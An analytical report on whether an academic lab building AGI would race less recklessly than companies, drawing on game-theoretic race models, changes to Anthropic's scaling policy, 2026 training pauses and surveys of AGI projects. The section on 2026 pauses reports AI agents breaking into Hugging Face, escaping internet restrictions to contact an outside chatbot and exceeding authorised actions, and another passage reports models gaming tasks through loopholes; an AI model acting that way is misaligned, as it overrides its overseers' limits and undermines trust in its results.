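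Yudkowsky and Soares don't think collaboration would solve the technical problem. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an international AI laboratory to an international team of alchemists, who would be no better at turning lead into gold than one working alone. MIRI's *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* concedes that governments could shut down a single project more easily, but only if they decided to.

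Time is a more ordinary obstacle. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, traces CERN from a proposal at a conference in 1949 to an agreed convention and budget, and the intervals he gives add up to 42 months. The member states still had to ratify the convention and build the laboratory. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if current trends lasted another year or two. If he is right, a new CERN would come too late unless governments first slowed the companies down.

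A proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors would give companies some of the time and outside criticism that make an academic lab attractive, without creating a new developer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they propose a deal between the major powers, including a verified slowdown by the United States and China, under which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly. The companies would disclose everything except their model weights, so that outsiders could check their work. The deal would need political agreement, which Axios notes is hard to reach with Congress gridlocked.

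## Whether rivalry makes builders neglect safety

Fortune (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do it alone. If one of them tried, competitors would overtake the company and its investors would remove its chief executive. An academic lab has no investors to remove its head, but a company can overtake a university at least as easily as it can overtake another company.

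Race models leave out almost everything about real organisations, but they show precisely how much care a builder that values safety can take and still compete with a rival.

### A race between teams that can cut corners

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

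A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot when capabilities differ by less than 1 and very little when they range up to 10.

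Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, es. Against that, the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

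s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams, more enmity and less importance of skill all lower the level of safety.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
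| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Enmity never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With the importance of skill at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

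In the model, teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' are never more dangerous than informed teams, which surprised the authors. The reason is that a team that can see a rival close behind has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. When μ and e are both low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer.

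Taken at face value, this result counts against founding an academic lab, since the lab would be one more team. But the model assumes that every team has the same enmity toward its rivals, and the point of an academic lab is to have less.

### Who is behind matters more than who is ahead

The case of two teams that know each other's capabilities shows what happens when their enmity differs. Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting therefore pays when

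s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can be as careful as Δ/e without tempting the follower, so it chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They assign both teams the same enmity, e, but only the follower's enmity matters in the derivation. They mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't work it out, so the examples below extend their model.

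Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the follower is a company with an enmity of 0.5. The leader then chooses s = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. This is true even if the leader is an academic lab that has no enmity and so doesn't mind losing. The lab takes this risk because the company, in equilibrium, has set its own safety at 0.2. If the lab slows down, the company will win, and the chance of disaster will be 80%.

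If the company leads and the academic lab follows with e = 0, the lab would undercut only if s − 0.2 were greater than s, which is impossible. The company can therefore choose complete safety and still win. In this model, how careful the leader can be depends on the rival's motives, so an academic lab does more good as a follower that won't undercut than as a careful leader.

The lab's own motives matter again if it can commit to a safety level before the company chooses one. Suppose the lab is ahead by 0.2 and makes a binding promise of complete safety. The company can then win with a safety level just below 0.8 and has no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. A lab with no enmity would make that promise and lose the race. A company with the same lead and an enmity above 0.5 would rather keep its safety level at 0.4 and win.

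This works only if no other company is close behind the first. If a second company is 0.2 behind, the two race and the winner's safety drops back to 0.4.

| In front | Behind | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Company | 0.4 | 60% |
| Academic lab | Company | 0.4 | 60% |
| Company | Academic lab | 1 | 0% |
| Academic lab that has committed to s = 1 | One company | Just under 0.8 | About 20% |
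| Academic lab that has committed to s = 1 | Two companies, 0.2 apart | 0.4 | 60% |

The outcome in the third row is the most attractive, but it assumes there is only one company. There are already several, and adding a harmless lab behind them would leave the leading company just as worried about the company in second place.

### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

In the Oxford model, safety takes time but no money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of "doom" if the firm gets to AGI first, but slows the firm down and so makes it less likely to be first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the first AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

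They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

A made-up example shows the logic. Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion to the winner, a catastrophe would cost every firm the equivalent of $2 trillion, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. In trillions of dollars, a firm expects

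0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 if it wins, and −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 if another firm wins

so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, and every firm still wants to be the one that builds it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" with a different kind of mathematics, which economists developed for deciding when to make an investment.

An academic lab that does not value the prize gets −0.8 in both cases, so it has no reason to join the race. But if the lab believes that its own AGI would carry only a 20% chance of catastrophe, winning is worth −0.4 to it, half as bad as letting a company win, and it should race. This is the fear of a less scrupulous rival that Coxon described at Anthropic. If the lab is wrong about being safer, it gains nothing by racing.

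More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it less dangerous only when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms can then spend some of the extra on safety. Above that number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The result concerns the resources of all the firms together, so it doesn't directly show what a large grant to one university would do. But it suggests that restricting compute across the industry could make AGI more dangerous if only a few firms are racing.

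### Adding a cautious competitor

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors include "cautious public entry", in which a government-sponsored project puts safety before speed, among the policies that can make people better off in some circumstances. Such a project offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to be more careful. The second effect is more interesting for an academic lab, which might never win the race. Their result on commitments is similar. If one firm can convince the others that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, the others should slow down as well.

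That requires the other builders to believe that the entrant will go slowly. A university lab with public, non-military money is fairly close to the proposed entrant, and its promise to go slowly would be easier to believe than a company's because nobody's salary depends on a launch. But if the lab started to hurry, perhaps to show its government some results before the next budget, the companies would have one more competitor to beat, and the fragmentation result suggests that they would speed up.

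Whether the companies speed up or slow down in response can easily matter more than anything the lab does itself. In the earlier made-up example, a lab with a 5% chance of winning reduced the total risk only from 20% to 19.5%. If the companies also slow down and their risk falls to 19%, the total falls to 18.55%, and most of the improvement comes from the companies.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, is less hopeful about a cautious competitor. In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest player's restrictions, so any stricter player can relax its own a little and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. All players end up equally reckless, at a level that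 depends only on the player who most wants to win.

An academic lab with even a slight wish to win would relax its safety precautions as the companies relaxed theirs. Only a lab that placed no value on winning would have no reason to do so. Polborn's example of that attitude is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton heard that an atomic bomb might make the oceans explode, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than risk ending mankind. He later settled on a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project went on after the calculations came out slightly below it. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", since the physicists could have been using the wrong model.

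Yet Polborn also finds that two competitors are usually the worst number, at least when players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. The temptation to loosen the rules is proportional to

((N − 1)/N²) × π/(1 + π/N)

where N is the number of players and π is the value that the most reckless one places on winning, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. With π = 0.1, this falls from 0.024 for two players to 0.016 for five. In a crowded contest, a small relaxation is less likely to change who wins.

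Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two papers' different results on the number of competitors come from their assumptions. In the earlier model, safety uses up no resources, and new players don't divide a fixed pool. A lab that kept the strictest rules wouldn't bring the benefit of an added competitor either, because it would hardly be competing. There seems to be no general answer to whether one more competitor makes a race more dangerous, so it is hard to recommend an academic entrant on these grounds alone.

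### Publishing progress

University researchers normally publish their work, so in a race their rivals can see how far the lab has got and catch up more easily.

In the Oxford model, the first effect is usually harmful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. They add luck, controlled by a number m that they call decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its only rival's wins about 52% of the time when m = 1, 65% when m = 6 and 99% when m = 50. The Oxford model is the case in which m is infinite.

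Public knowledge of capabilities can ease the pressure to race if teams learn they are far apart, or add to it if they learn they are close. When luck matters, cutting corners on safety gains so little that even close teams mostly don't do it, and openness becomes safer than secrecy. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a preliminary draft, works through one case in which openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy only when the parameter m is above 6.

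The draft names AI development led by academia as a situation in which everyone would know everyone's capabilities. Whether that is good depends on how people reach AGI. If AGI requires a new idea, the race is mostly luck and a lab can safely announce its progress. If it only requires scaling up known methods on bigger computers, a small lead is more likely to be decisive and announcing progress could be dangerous. Progress since the early 2010s has relied heavily on compute, which is a reason to worry. The model assumes that both sides' capabilities become public, so the draft's analysis doesn't cover a university that publishes while companies keep their secrets.

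The second effect, helping rivals catch up, is simpler and looks worse for the lab. In the earlier example, a lab was 0.2 ahead of a company and could maintain a safety level of 0.4. If the company reads the lab's papers and halves the gap, the lab can maintain a level of only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Publishing the weights, which is also a security problem, would close the gap entirely and reduce the safety level to zero. A lab in front would therefore do better to publish its test results and safety methods and withhold whatever made its system more capable.

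Sharing progress is less risky when a lab is in second place. If the lab's enmity is zero, meaning it doesn't mind another team winning, it can tell the leader everything about its progress without giving the leader a reason to hurry. But its papers could still help a third team that does want to win.

### Watching a rival stop

In all of these models the builders choose only once, but real builders watch each other for years and could respond to a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

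In their model, two firms improve their technology until they stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's profits and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. A firm continues developing while the percentage gain in profit exceeds the chance of disaster. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk, the firm would continue. If the risk were 4%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stopped too.

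When two firms can each see immediately that the other has stopped, and each knows the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. Each is willing to stop there because it knows the other will do the same. But the race never ends sooner than a firm with no rival would have stopped, and such a firm still accepts some risk for profit. Even without rivalry, then, a company would have a reason to go further than an academic lab that sells nothing, which is a real advantage for the lab.

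The result depends a good deal on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop racing. If trust is low, both keep racing and disaster is certain. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race to disaster. At levels of trust in between, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects the other to do.

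Detecting sooner that a firm has stopped generally helps, but it can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar complication, in which verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

A university lab ought to be easier to trust to stop than a company, since its rivals know that it gains little by going on. Open publication would also make it easier to see that the lab had stopped. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another result by Fudenberg and Koh, that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So the openness that lets a company catch up with the lab could also help both of them stop. The problem, again, is that there is more than one company, and trusting the university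 won't do much to reassure two companies that distrust each other.

Whether rivals race can also depend on timing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. If they are level with each other and only slightly ahead of what is safe, both pause, but if they are far ahead of what is safe, both race. An academic lab that wanted to encourage a pause would therefore have to do so early. Its safety research might not be enough by itself, since in this model even very fast progress on safety doesn't rule out a race.

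### What the models assume

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common comparison of the AGI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. RAND, an American research organisation, expects incentives to favour speeding up until builders can coordinate on a shared understanding of the global risks, but admits that its model leaves out much of the complexity of real races.

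Some evidence counts against the Oxford model. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the top AI labs regularly published their capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the model's prediction. They wrote this when companies were more open than they are now. They also question the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. When losers can cause a disaster too, each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the race becomes more dangerous. They advise against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

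A more serious problem for the academic case is the assumption that an academic lab has no enmity. In these models, enmity is the value a team loses when a rival succeeds safely, and greed is only one possible cause. Professors want credit for discoveries. A government that pays for a lab may want to beat another country. Even a public-spirited professor might believe that a company with sole control of AGI would use it to dominate everyone else, and think this nearly as bad as a disaster. That professor's enmity would be close to 1, higher than the 0.5 assumed for the company. The models do not represent theft or the abuse of power separately, so a reasonable fear of either counts as a reason to race.

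The Oxford model's results are very sensitive to the builders' enmity and the gap between them, but nobody has measured the enmity of a real company or university, or the gap between two of them on the model's scale. If an academic lab leads a company by 0.2, lowering the company's enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 lets the lab choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to zero.

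## How companies have acted under commercial pressure

Nobody has measured how much companies mind losing to each other, but we can observe what they do when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. If commercial pressure makes companies less careful, we would expect them to weaken safety rules that get in their way and launch models despite bad test results. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, while OpenAI called off a launch after a model did badly in tests. Both companies were under commercial pressure, so neither case shows what a builder without it would have done.

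### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

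Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier versions. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training and release | Anthropic makes no promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic adopts them, but may lower them if rivals don't have equivalent ones | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry, and adopts them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
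| Models that speed up AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Only the higher threshold remains, and reaching it commits Anthropic to pursuing goals it has set itself |
| Safeguards already in use | Anthropic maintains them | Anthropic maintains them |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

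Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked, because from the second version of the policy on, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is responsible for people's impression that it had made a firm commitment. In a comment under that piece, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding.

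Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said one firm might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's underlying argument was that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

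Profit isn't among these reasons, but few companies would list it. The timing is somewhat suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, and with it the duty to make a written case. Anthropic did publish a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which it had promised separately. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November the company had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, presumably the higher threshold that remained. Under the old policy, Anthropic would then have had to adopt stricter safeguards or pause.

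On balance, Williams and Freund defend the rewrite as more honest than a promise Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They note that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have meant expensive safeguards or a halt. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with arguments that only have to seem reasonable to Anthropic.

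Anthropic's models were changing faster than anyone could test them, which is probably the clearest example of speed itself making a company less careful. A university lab would find the tests just as hard to interpret, but it would lose less by admitting that a threshold had been crossed. If it wasn't in a hurry, it could also wait for the laboratory trials to finish before training the next model.

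### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the latest independent grading and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts did the grading, using public data and the companies' survey answers.

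In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers preparations for controlling human-level AI. No company got above a D+ in that category, and six of the nine got an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute behind the index found the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models became more powerful.

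The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and four companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute has also campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it isn't neutral. More importantly for the comparison with universities, it graded no academic labs. A university team that ignored safety, as many did in GCRI's survey, would presumably fail too.

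The ranking also doesn't fit the simplest claim about commercial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly for the lead and have a lot of money at stake, yet they got the two best grades. Tests of the models also show large differences between companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports December results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, on how often models exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's two tested models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, whose larger models did best in a test of resisting hidden malicious instructions. But all these firms sell AI in the same market, so market pressure alone can't explain the differences.

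### Military contracts and resignations

Profit explains more of the companies' dealings with armed forces. The institute's reviewers noted that several companies that once banned military uses had "gradually reversed course". Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind after raising concerns about its defence agreements. According to NDTV Profit, he accused Google of breaking its AI ethics promises, because its licence for the Pentagon set no enforceable limits on using the technology in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance. Google replied that keeping users safe remained its top priority. Management had backed down after the 2018 staff petition, but this time Turner left. Some of his former colleagues in London are trying to form a union.

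The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", even though they ranked it first. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* report that linked Anthropic's technology to an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Yet the Pentagon banned Anthropic for a time over disagreements about AI safety, so the company apparently kept some limits and lost an important customer as a result.

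An academic lab would avoid these compromises only as long as it took no military contracts.

Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic mostly complaining of competition between developers, argued that it could make safety harder to prioritise and called for more coordination between companies and governments. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has since pledged to donate his Anthropic shares, which makes it harder to accuse him of seeking money.

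Company priorities also affect which safety research gets resources, so a rich company's total safety budget is a poor guide to how much any one line of research receives. At Google DeepMind, Rishub Jain worked on combining human and AI oversight of models. In 2024 his team found that the combination was only modestly better than AI alone at spotting vulnerabilities. His colleagues lost interest, and he left the team and continued the work in his free time, paying for some of the computing power himself. After leaving the company in May 2026, he co-founded a non-profit with $6.5 million, where he says he will have more resources for this work than he had at Google.

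People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and employees who think their company is careful have less reason to go to the press. Accounts from people who resigned are therefore better evidence of the kinds of pressure staff face than of how common those pressures are.

### Pauses in 2026

One of Anthropic's first acts of restraint may also have been the one that set it back the most. It kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. From early April it gave access only to a handful of trusted organisations, because the model was good at finding security flaws that criminals could exploit. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very critical blog post, quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Anthropic acted without waiting for an accident, but withholding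 a model from the public protects mainly against misuse, since staff and selected partners can still run a misaligned system. The US government was also responsible for some of the restriction in June, because from 12 to 30 June it barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, but only after their models had harmed outsiders. After a July accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic then announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations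 and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had its own reason to do so, besides OpenAI's example, because its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

In September OpenAI went further and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traces this pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run before pausing the rest of the work. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

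Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is better evidence of care than either training pause, because OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model. However, OpenAI lost little time, as it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, at most seven weeks after the earlier model was due. The September pause must have been at least partly over by then.

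On 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. He wanted to use the time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. The delay didn't follow an incident of its own, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no credible fear of a security incident prompted it either. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) says that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and that over 100 more were following.

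Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

The blog Tech Trenches doubts that the delay was much of a sacrifice. No outsider saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway. But Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

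In that prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The offering still raised $81.3 billion. Investors evidently didn't punish the company for delaying a few weeks out of caution, though they may have thought the delay trivial or good for its reputation. Nobody knows how they would react to a delay of several years.

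Competitors didn't stop when Anthropic did. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. OpenAI replied to Amodei within hours, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, but it did not offer a delay of its own. The companies will apparently stop for a few weeks when their own systems fail. Anthropic has shown that a company may also do so without such a failure, though Amodei had by then spent months citing the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to slow down.

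### Asking others to slow down too

More than 1,100 researchers at leading labs have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help slow AI development. If one company could easily slow down alone, they might have asked their own employers first.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same admission. His September essay proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which is to give outside evaluators access. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He says some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. The third depends on agreement with authoritarian governments.

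Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. In his November proposals, Amodei called for a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. He would therefore accept a delay about four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too, which gives a rough measure of the problem. The gap may narrow, since he calls the 14-day wait an experiment that could be extended.

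This admission should be treated warily because "We can't slow down unless everyone does" is a convenient belief for a company that doesn't want to do more. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI, whose head Elon Musk endorsed the essay, had raised $20 billion to speed up its own development. Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

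OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators, but Mowshowitz says neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A university lab would have fewer trade secrets, although it would still need to hide anything that could help a less careful builder.

Governments mostly responded badly, and the two objections Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* were unrelated to company profits. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

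### Which pressures a university would escape

Profit is the most likely explanation for companies' looser rules on military use and for some of their secrecy towards evaluators. It also gives a company a reason to keep releasing products while calling for a slowdown. An academic lab would face little of this commercial pressure.

An academic lab would find rivalry harder to escape than commercial pressure. Anthropic now promises stronger safeguards only if its competitors adopt them or it has a clear lead, much as the leading team behaves in the Oxford race model. A university that cared about being first would have the same reason to set that condition.

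Even without greed or ambition, a developer can feel compelled to keep up with competitors because it believes in its mission. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. A professor who sincerely held that view, or who believed that the world needs at least one careful lab at the front, could decide to keep up with the companies too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer keeps up for its mission or for its shareholders.

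Studying a builder with a mission but nothing to sell would help to separate the two motives. The closest existing examples are the "neolabs", research companies founded by well-known AI scientists who left large firms. Singh cites a count of 29, with $23 billion in total funding, and fewer than 35% have released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has raised $8 billion and says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It therefore doesn't have to launch a new chatbot every few months, but it still has investors to repay, and superintelligence is the only product it plans to repay them with. Only slightly more than half of the neolabs have published any code, so freedom from short-term sales hasn't made them especially open.

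Government pressure would affect a university at least as much as a company. The US government has blocked one of Anthropic's releases abroad, excluded the company from military work over its safety limits and refused to support a slowdown. Anthropic could withstand losing the government as a customer because it had many others. A publicly funded lab might have only one funder, and if that funder wanted to win the race to AGI, the lab would find it harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

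Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the strongest evidence against the companies, but a university might have done the same. Anthropic's stated reasons were ambiguous tests, unhelpful governments, careless rivals and safeguards that no single developer could provide. All four would apply to a university determined to stay at the frontier. Either institution could have kept the promise if it had been willing to fall behind.

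## How universities have handled dangerous research

No university has had to keep a safety promise at the frontier of AI, so there is no academic equivalent of Anthropic's decision. But university researchers have tried to build AGI on a small scale, and they have worked for decades with explosives, dangerous germs and members of the public. We can use their record to test some of the predictions behind the case for academic labs, such as the prediction that a small team will listen to a single worried member.

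### Projects that set out to build AGI

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first count of AGI projects. GCRI, its publisher, concluded that academic projects were "especially absent on safety" and reached much the same conclusion in its 2020 survey.

The researchers looked for projects in AGI journals, conference papers and web searches. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years. They then gave each project one of four safety labels based on what it had published. "Active" projects had dedicated safety work, "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem without working on it, and "dismissive" ones argued that the concern was mistaken. Projects with too little information to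 judge were labeled "unspecified".

Of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey, GCRI classed 15 as at least partly academic and 45 as at least partly corporate. Of the 13 purely academic projects, 5 (38%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones (45%). That gap is too small to support a strong conclusion, because if one more of the 13 academic projects had been active or moderate, the academic share would have been slightly higher than the corporate one, at 46%.

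The missing data are a bigger problem, because the researchers could not establish any position on safety for 38 of the 72 projects and counted those projects as not engaged. Only four projects dismissed the concern. A company that wants customers and investors has a reason to put a page about responsible AI on its website, whereas a professor writing papers about memory and attention doesn't. So the survey may partly measure who writes about safety in public.

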